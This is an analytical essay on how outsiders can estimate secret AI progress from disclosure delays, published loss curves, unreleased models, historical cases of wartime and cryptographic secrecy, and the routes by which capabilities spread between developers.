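If doctors have reported 40 of last week's cases, and they normally report 40 percent of cases within a week, the estimated total is 100. Discoveries can be estimated the same way. If 40 percent normally become public within three months, then 40 public discoveries from the latest quarter imply about 100 in total.

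The correction fails if the delays have changed. As with the slope formula, faster disclosure then looks like faster discovery. Suppose companies now disclose 80 percent of their discoveries within three months. If 40 have been disclosed, the true total is 50, and the estimate of 100 is twice as high as it should be. If companies disclose only 20 percent in that time, the true total is 200, and the estimate is half what it should be.

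Results that companies never disclose cause an error that waiting does not fix. The normal share is calculated from past discoveries that eventually became public, so the correction can only estimate how many discoveries will become public. If companies keep half their discoveries secret forever, an estimate of 100 means they actually made 200. If discoveries then double to 400 while the secret share rises to three-quarters, the public total stays at 100.

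Health agencies can check their correction for reporting delays because many records give both the day symptoms began and the day the case was reported. Records of AI discoveries usually give only the date of disclosure, so outsiders have to guess what share of discoveries is normally disclosed within a given period. When that share is small, the estimate of total discoveries is very sensitive to chance. If only 5 percent of discoveries are normally disclosed within three months, two reports in that time imply 40 discoveries and three imply 60.

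### Discoveries in security, mathematics and optimisation

METR ran into these problems in August 2026, when it tried to find out whether AI had sped up discovery. *How much has discovery accelerated?* used public records of software flaws, solved mathematical problems and improved algorithms to look for a change of slope around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in security, a probable one in mathematics and no clear one in optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

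The security result is too large for changes in disclosure to explain. The cURL project published 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 between 1 January and 24 June 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. Quicker disclosure alone could cause that only if the delay between finding a flaw and publishing it had fallen by three and a half years in less than six months. For Microsoft, whose published flaws rose to about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, the delay would have had to fall by 11 months. A drop of that size is more plausible at one company, but OpenSSL and Firefox also saw steep rises in published flaws.

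The published counts may even understate how fast people are finding flaws. Microsoft dates its records by when it fixed and disclosed each flaw, and it publishes most of them in monthly batches. Unfixed flaws, which include most of those from Project Glasswing, may not appear at all. When repairs are the bottleneck, the count shows how fast people repair software rather than how fast AI finds flaws. Correcting for the delay would not help much. Dividing the count by Glasswing's share of about 4 percent would multiply any error by 25, and shares from earlier years would be too high because maintainers had far fewer reports to handle then.

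Records of attacks take longer to appear. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers may have no use for most of the new flaws. But they often exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so the count of exploited flaws could still rise.

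In mathematics, the lists of problems are short enough for disclosure timing to matter. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians solved 13 problems on Ben Green's list, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, mathematicians and AI models had solved three more, one of them only in part, compared with about 1.2 expected at the old rate. If the time needed to write up and publish a solution had shrunk by a year, nearly two extra solutions would have appeared in that period, enough to explain the whole excess. Chance could also explain it, since three or more solutions would appear in about one such period in nine if they arrived at random at the old rate.

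The list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which is much longer, also shows a rise. But METR had to date each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, a method the list's maintainer had warned against.

The Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all appeared after the study's data ended, and they removed most of the doubt about mathematics. But a monthly count by publication date would put nearly all of OpenAI's results in October, even though its model had solved more than 100 open problems by 21 September.

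Undisclosed discoveries matter most in optimisation. METR collected seven optimisation series, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of a chess program and the speed of software for planning problems. AI had contributed records to two of them, but none of the seven showed a clear acceleration. METR found this puzzling and suggested several explanations. For example, people may have spent less on AI for optimisation than on AI for finding flaws, or optimisation problems may be harder for AI. METR also thought it quite plausible that AI companies were improving their own algorithms faster and keeping the improvements secret.

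That explanation is especially likely for training methods, which are worth more to a company while rivals lack them. Companies had also announced internal gains that would not appear in any of the seven series. Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make text generation over 15 percent more efficient. Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help customers build frontier language models. Such restrictions could slow public discoveries without affecting the company's own research.

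### Hidden measurements and hidden models

Three months after METR's study, OpenAI disclosed some of its hidden progress in training. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

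*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

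Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss values and finds a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. The exact ratio depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's later range as four to ten times.

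Most of these values were previously unpublished measurements of public models. Customers had been using the models for months or years but could not calculate the loss, because OpenAI's test text was private and customers receive models only after further training. The chart also included an unreleased model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts that model's loss at 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model on this measure.

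Hiding a measurement and hiding a model affect a trend differently. Once a company publishes a hidden measurement, outsiders can plot it at the model's release date and get the slope they would have found at the time. They learned of the February break nine months late, but the delay did not distort its size. A hidden model leaves a gap at the end of the curve, where forecasters most need data. How far ahead the hidden model is in time also depends on the rate of progress. A difference of 0.029 equals about ten weeks at OpenAI's recent rate, but 16 months at its earlier one.

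On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with the company's own loss curve, which included three hidden models. Anthropic also gave their scores on its internal version of the ECI. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts. It lists Fable 5.2 under November because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports its release on 9 November, although 机器之心 dates it to September.

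| Anthropic model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In August the best unreleased model was only 1.2 points ahead of the best released one. By November the gap was 6.9 points. Between those months the released models gained 4.8 points and the unreleased ones 10.5, so outsiders saw less than half of the progress inside the company. By the slope formula, the lag was growing by about half a year each year, almost the same as in the hypothetical example.

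Three unreleased models over three months are weak evidence for a trend, and the scores are imprecise. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. An error that size could easily account for the August difference, though the November difference is harder to dismiss.

The measured trend in loss depends heavily on which models and dates it includes. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Over the next seven months, to the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it fell by 0.013, or about 0.022 a year, which is barely faster. If the second period ends with November's unreleased model instead, the rate is a little over 0.04 a year, about twice as fast. But that compares Mythos Preview on its announcement date with a model that Anthropic had not announced. Counting Mythos Preview from 24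 February, when staff began using it, lowers the rate to about 0.035. Cotra and Denain avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of their fit.

Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies tested their models on different text, so the loss values aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's disclosures also support METR's suspicion about hidden progress in optimisation. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. These statements show that public records of optimisation missed much of the progress that mattered to AI developers, though not that algorithms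 were improving faster than before.

Some measurements remain unpublished even when an outside evaluator has seen them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research there, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

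### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

A change in release timing alone cannot explain OpenAI's February break. If actual progress had continued at 0.022 a year, the lag between training a model and releasing it would have to have shrunk by about four and a half years between February and November, but the lag for GPT-4 was only seven months.

But companies can also take a long time to turn a better training method into a large model that works. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this kind of backlog explains most of the break. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied those two years of ordinary research while quickly scaling up with computing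 power it had not been able to use. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

If research advanced steadily, the slope formula gives a backlog close to gw's two years. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.047 a year on average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If research advanced at that rate throughout, the slower fall before February means that unused research built up by about half a year each year, reaching roughly 1.7 years by then. The faster fall afterwards would have used it up by November. The match with gw's figure is weak evidence, because any slow period followed by a fast one implies a backlog of some length.

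If the backlog explanation is right, the decline in OpenAI's loss should soon slow to about 0.05 a year. If AI is speeding up research, the decline should stay near 0.156 a year or accelerate. OpenAI's unreleased model offers an early test. A released model should match its loss by late January 2027 on the fast trend, or by about June on the slow one. But OpenAI might keep the model internal for safety reasons, which would flatten the curve and make the backlog explanation look right even if it were wrong. The dates when OpenAI finished pretraining each model would therefore give a better test than release dates, if the company published them.

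Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. AI may already have contributed to the break that began in early 2026, but a forecast about later breakthroughs gives little reason to think so.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but thinks it possible.

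He also points out that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces. GPT-4o's larger pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement if OpenAI did not adjust for it. But the change happened in 2024, so it could not have caused a break in 2026. At most, it made the earlier trend look too flat, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

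### Why capability scores show no such break

If OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at predicting text, we might expect their scores on other tests to jump too. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI) shows a break at that time. Hidden models cannot explain the discrepancy, because METR found the break in models that OpenAI had already released. Both indices can miss hidden models, though, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), where the MCI appears, covers only public ones.

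METR proposed another explanation in a research note on 5 December. According to Techkoll, the note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. Reasoning models can write thousands of words of working, and both indices allow this. Developers improve models' use of long answers mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Pretraining loss does not measure this skill because it comes from predicting one piece of text at a time, before reinforcement learning begins.

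OpenAI's models fit this explanation well. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, as Lorica notes, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored only 137. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the score rose at about 24 points a year with hardly any change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose at about 17 points a year while loss fell by 0.141. Better use of long answers seems to have driven the gains in the first period, and better pretraining seems to have contributed more in the second, but overall progress did not accelerate.

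METR calls this a possible explanation in a research note, a format that gets less review than its reports. If the explanation is right, outsiders who followed the ECI missed a change in how OpenAI was achieving its gains, but not a sudden jump in what its public models could do. The change matters for forecasts because a company that has just made pretraining work again may be able to add further gains from reinforcement learning.

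The ECI trend can also mislead because its leading score comes from whichever company is ahead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still being updated, nostalgebraist (2024) separates the companies and finds that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a forecaster who treats the second change as a new industry-wide acceleration is counting the same advance twice.

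## What silence and indirect evidence can reveal

A trend can include only disclosed results. Outsiders can learn about the rest only by noticing that expected papers are missing or by finding other traces of the secret work. Nuclear physics and cryptography are good tests of whether this is possible, because we now know from participants and archives who knew what, and when.

### The fission papers that stopped

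In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee there, feared that each split would release more neutrons and start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. According to *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, Szilard and several friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. This arrangement puts r close to 1 in the partial-result inequality, because a team can keep quiet without losing the credit.

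A team in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot turned the plan down. Its members doubted that everyone would keep to it and feared that those who broke it would overshadow them. A mistaken American news report also led them to believe that the most important facts were already leaking out. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

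American physicists began to keep secrets a year later. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors. That spring Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley still published the first step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which soon blocked all the sensitive ones.

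Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940. When he searched the journals, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme.

Flyorov was right that a secret American project existed, but he could not tell from the silence when it had started. When the American papers stopped, physicists were censoring themselves without government involvement, and the official uranium committee had done almost nothing. Someone who noticed the gap in the autumn of 1940 would have inferred a large government project when the government had hardly begun one. The papers stopped when physicists became worried, well before they had a bomb.

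The silence was also a poor guide to the size of each country's effort, since Germany was as quiet as the United States but had no crash programme. Nor could anyone infer the hidden results from it. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be used in a reactor, and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water, which was much rarer. Knowing that the Americans had stopped publishing would not have corrected that mistake.

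Soviet leaders also had better evidence than missing papers. By October 1941, six months before Flyorov's letter, Soviet intelligence had the text of a British report on the military use of atomic energy, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the institute where Flyorov had worked. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether the letter alone would have made any difference. Even with both warnings, Stalin ran only a modest programme until the bombing of Hiroshima.

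### Secrets in cryptography that nobody inferred

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. By 1970, James Ellis, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had proposed that this was possible, and within a few years he and two colleagues had methods for doing it. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the 1970s without knowing that anyone had already found it.

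Schneier (1996) recalls in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that almost nobody published research on cryptography in the early 1970s. GCHQ's mathematicians also worked in secret from the start, so outsiders had no way to notice that papers were missing. The first hint came from Ellis himself. When he met Diffie in 1982, he told him "you did more with it than we did" and revealed nothing else, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

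An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Many outsiders noticed the omission and wrongly suspected that IBM had hidden a weakness in the cipher that would let somebody break it.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that by 1974 the team that designed DES knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the differences through the cipher. The secret key affects both messages equally as they enter each of the cipher's lookup tables, so it cancels out of the comparison. The team chose the tables to resist this attack by ensuring that, for any given input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible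 pairs could produce the same output difference.

After talks with the US National Security Agency, IBM kept the design rules for the Data Encryption Standard secret because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Academics published the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM's team knew of it. Coppersmith, who had been on the team, revealed that earlier knowledge only shortly before Biham and Shamir published their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

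The cipher was better evidence than IBM's silence, because researchers recovered several of the design rules by studying the published tables. A product can reveal part of what its makers know, although people may not recognise the evidence until they have made the same discovery.

### When a missing paper means something

Flyorov's inference worked because many physicists had been publishing openly on fission. He knew whose papers to expect, and they all stopped appearing within a short time. The American silence was stronger evidence than the British one, because the United States stayed out of the war until the end of 1941. British scientists had withheld anything that might have military value once their country was at war.

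Even so, a missing response can have an ordinary explanation. According to an account quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of an American reply to Flyorov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The bookseller points out that the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939, which gave Americans another reason not to reply.

AI is an extremely active field with well-known researchers, but many of those at frontier developers already publish little about their best work. One more missing paper therefore means less than it did in 1940. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a research group has made a breakthrough. In an open field, a group without a breakthrough might publish nothing for a year only 5 percent of the time, and a group with one 80 percent of the time. After a silent year, the chance of a breakthrough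 is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64 percent.

Now suppose the group works for a company that rarely lets its researchers publish. It is silent 80 percent of the time without a breakthrough and 95 percent of the time with one. The chance is then

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 12 percent.

The observer has learned almost nothing from a year of silence. Watching more people at the same company may not help. If ten researchers each decided independently whether to publish, and all ten went quiet, the chance would rise to 38 percent. But a single company policy can silence all ten, and then the silence of the other nine adds no information.

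A paper is more informative than silence at such a company. With the same figures, seeing a paper lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 10 percent to about 3 percent. But a company could fool an observer who relied on this by continuing to publish old work, as Andrew Wiles did.

In open fields, silence often raises false alarms. Suppose an agency watches 200 groups, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a breakthrough, and groups go silent at the rates in the first example. In a typical year, one or two groups will go silent because of a breakthrough and about ten for other reasons, such as a change of topic or a lost grant. Flyorov avoided this problem because a whole field had gone silent at once.

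The closest thing to a sudden stop at an AI company would be a gap in something it normally publishes. If a developer had reported every model's score on a test of hacking skill and then left out the score for a new model, outsiders would know exactly which result was missing and from which developer. But they could not safely infer the reason, as the suspicions about DES show. The model might have done alarmingly well, or the test might have become too easy to be worth running.

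METR made a similar inference from public records that had not accelerated, and suspected that companies were hiding better algorithms. Those records alone could not show which improvements were missing or how large they were.

### Staff, spending and physical traces

During the Second World War, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain who had helped show that a uranium bomb was feasible, wanted to know whether Germany was building one. As he explains in the American Institute of Physics' *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, he used a German journal that listed each university's physics lectures every semester. He trusted the lists because people nearby would have noticed if a professor listed as lecturing was absent.

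Nearly all the physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. But Werner Heisenberg was not listed as lecturing, and a student at his university thanked a different professor for help with a topic that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that Germany had some work under way but no crash programme.

The lists were useful mainly because they showed who had not left. A country could hardly run an enormous secret project while its physicists were all still teaching. Missing lecturers would have been ambiguous evidence, because physicists also left for other war work. Similar lists for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, partly because of atomic research and partly because of that other work.

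AI companies publish nothing like those lists. Outsiders can often see when a well-known researcher joins a company, but not when the company moves fifty people between projects. A researcher may also change jobs for money or because of a quarrel. The most useful observation might again be a negative one. If nearly all of a company's specialists in a field had left and it was not replacing them, a major secret effort in that field would be less likely.

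Job advertisements and orders for computer chips can appear long before a result, which makes them attractive for early warning. But they are evidence of what a company is attempting, which may fail. If gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining is right, the company had computing power for two years that it could not use well, and an observer who treated its chip purchases as a sign of progress would have raised the alarm too early. The opposite error is also possible, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed.

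The best indirect evidence is an effect of the capability that its owner cannot hide. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in August 1949. A new American system for detecting distant tests picked it up, and President Truman announced it three weeks later. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thinks the test might have stayed secret if the system had not been ready in time.

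An AI model that stays inside a company may have no visible effect on the outside world, but it could if the company used it there. For example, volunteers who maintain widely used software might receive a series of unusually good reports of security flaws before anybody announced the model that had found them. If the volunteers compared the reports they had received, they would have evidence that somebody had the capability, though they might not know who.

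### Rumours

Rumours can reach outsiders sooner than any of these traces, but they are hard to check. In early 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram, opened by a secretary by mistake, that contained the words "Joliot's experiments secret". He correctly concluded that Joliot was working on fission. But Weart found that the telegram may have had nothing to do with fission, because Joliot had not yet started those experiments when the addressee left Paris. Szilard had no way of knowing that his evidence was probably irrelevant.

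Repetition makes a rumour sound more reliable than it is, because ten people may have heard it from the same source. A rumour can also grow as it spreads, as did the one about two Millennium Prize Problems that led OpenAI to work on one of them.

AI rumours often reach competitors first. Buck reports that some AI companies are good at tracking gossip about their rivals, and that friends at one company are often a good source on another. A commenter on Buck's essay believed that far more information flows between developers than from developers to the public. If so, a leak may help rivals catch up before a government learns of it. That would shorten the spread lag but leave the government's disclosure lag unchanged.

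### What 2.5 months of foresight means

In 2026, Buck estimated that working inside a frontier developer is about as useful as 2.5 months of foresight. The estimate came from a thought experiment comparing two options: taking a job at a frontier developer and seeing what its employees normally see, or owning a crystal ball that showed everything Buck would know n months later. Buck estimated the n at which the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well.

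Buck chose 2.5 by judgement, after considering three kinds of private information. The most valuable was about safety, such as how companies train their models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do. Early knowledge of what models can do came second, because companies now tend to release models soon after testing them. Training algorithms came last, because Buck doubts that the leading companies have many decisive secrets, given that open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones despite less computing power and worse data.

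A government watching for dangerous capabilities would care most about learning early what models can do, but Buck's estimate gave less weight to that knowledge. Companies also restrict information internally, although Buck thinks being a technical employee probably closes more than half the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Employees learn little about other developers' secrets, so access to every company would be worth more than 2.5 months. Some developments, such as the success of ChatGPT and the quality of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, surprised insiders too.

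Buck was not very sure of the figure and wanted someone to survey company staff properly. The employees who gave similar estimates were an informal sample and may share Buck's outlook.

Some readers thought the estimate missed important things. One pointed out that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, but the reader still found them much more informative than public discussion. The same reader struggled to reconcile the number of well-kept trade secrets with closed models' small lead over open-weight ones. Open-weight models may have learned from the outputs of closed models, and Buck accepts that this would make open-weight developers' own methods look more advanced than they are. Another reader argued that open-weight models are much further behind on tasks unlike coding.

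A single average also hides how much secrets vary in duration. If nine secrets last one month each and a tenth lasts 16 months, the average is 2.5 months. Someone planning research could work with that average, but a government worried about one dangerous capability needs to know about the 16-month case. OpenAI's reasoning method was one of these longer-lasting secrets, staying secret for at least ten months.

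The estimate may no longer hold if one developer gets far enough ahead to delay its releases, because Buck thinks gossip might stop too. The 2.5-month estimate depends on a steady supply of rumours, because the crystal ball shows only what Buck would eventually hear, and Buck hears a lot. If employees stopped talking, outsiders would fall further behind even if the company kept the same publication schedule. Progress might also be much faster by then, so the public could learn of a safety decision only after it had become irreversible.

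## How long a capability stays with one developer

If employees stopped talking, outsiders would hear of new capabilities later. A warning is of little use once everybody has the capability, so whether outsiders would still hear in time depends on how long the capability takes to spread (the spread lag). Others can get it by at least six routes, and a developer's silence slows only some of them.

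### Six routes and when each one opens

| Route | When the clock starts | What others still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | When rivals start on the problem, possibly before the first developer succeeds | Everything |
| Staff moves and gossip | When employees know what works | Train a model |
| Theft | When the trained model exists | Nothing, if they steal the model itself |
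| Published methods | When the developer publishes | Train a model |
| Distillation | When rivals can use the model, normally at release | Collect its answers and train on them |
| Open-weight release | When the weights go online, sometimes after the announcement | Nothing |

Rediscovery, staff moves and theft can all happen while a model is still internal. A thief who copies the model can use it the same day, but someone who learns only the method must still build a model. In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a company that knows exactly how to copy a rival's model on the day it comes out would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and longer if it had to find out what works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited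 public information about it. Rivals may also start work after learning only that something is possible, as OpenAI did when it heard the rumour about the Millennium Prize Problems.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the skill of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller models learn less from distillation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with nearly the same number of active parameters scored 72.6 percent, and a very small one scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a company needs several-fold, which would not fully make up for the tenfold advantage that leading developers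 have over many of their Chinese competitors.

Open-weight developers cannot distil a model that nobody outside its developer can use, so if they rely heavily on distillation, keeping a model internal lengthens the spread lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for the speed of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is that it is very good at its job. If so, hiding American models would not slow it down much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, does badly on the hardest hacking tasks. That would mean the skills that worry governments most also spread most slowly.

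Open-weight developers sometimes announce a model before anyone can download it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Defenders who see such an announcement know the capability will probably soon be available to everyone, and sometimes they know the planned date.

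### Discoveries made more than once

A developer can guard its model and pay its staff to stay, but it cannot stop others from discovering the same capability. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, as Stein recounts in *The Economics of Science*. His list doesn't show how often rediscovery happens, because he did not count the discoveries that only one person made. The management scholar Michaël Bikard looks for recent "idea twins" by searching for papers that other scientists regularly cite together, but this method misses any team that gave up when a rival published.

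The protein archive gives exact dates for some of these races. On 27 April 2005 a team at the Scripps Research Institute deposited the structure of the protein toll-like receptor 3, and the archive made it public on 28 June. A team at the US National Institutes of Health had deposited the same structure on 27 June. If we take the deposit dates as the dates of achievement, the spread lag was 61 days and the disclosure lag was 62, so the warning time was minus one day. The archive keeps a typical structure confidential for about five months, which gives a rival plenty of time to finish. Even so, teams lose a race of this kind for only about 3 percent of structures.

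Two estimates from 2017 differ on how often separate people find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 attack programs that exploited secret flaws. They estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including browsers and Android, and found that 15 to 20 percent had a second discoverer within a year.

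The two teams counted different things. The RAND figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, so it is probably too low as a measure of rediscovery. The higher figure comes from popular programs that many people were searching at once, so it may be too high for obscure ones. Both estimates are older than the AI models that now search for flaws. If several developers use similar models to search the same program, the models could find many of the same flaws within weeks, and a flaw that one company keeps to itself would be unlikely to stay secret for a year.

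### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most measurements of how long a capability takes to spread compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

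That test favors open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the ECI at its release in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the test can treat the two models as equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI has measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so that difference amounts to about seven months.

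Between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. For roughly the same years, Epoch AI put the lag for open-weight models at only three months, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Much of the rest probably arises because the comparison between countries treated models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

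*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the lag was about three months on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another scale that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because nobody released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

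The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3's results on several computer security tests.

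### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. For example, DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind, using tests it had chosen before seeing the results. The model scored 90 percent on a public science test, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 91 percent. But on a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6.

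The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks, where open-weight models trail by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some of that difference could come from how people run the tests. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts, which sometimes run the models badly. Poor hosting cannot explain CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup.

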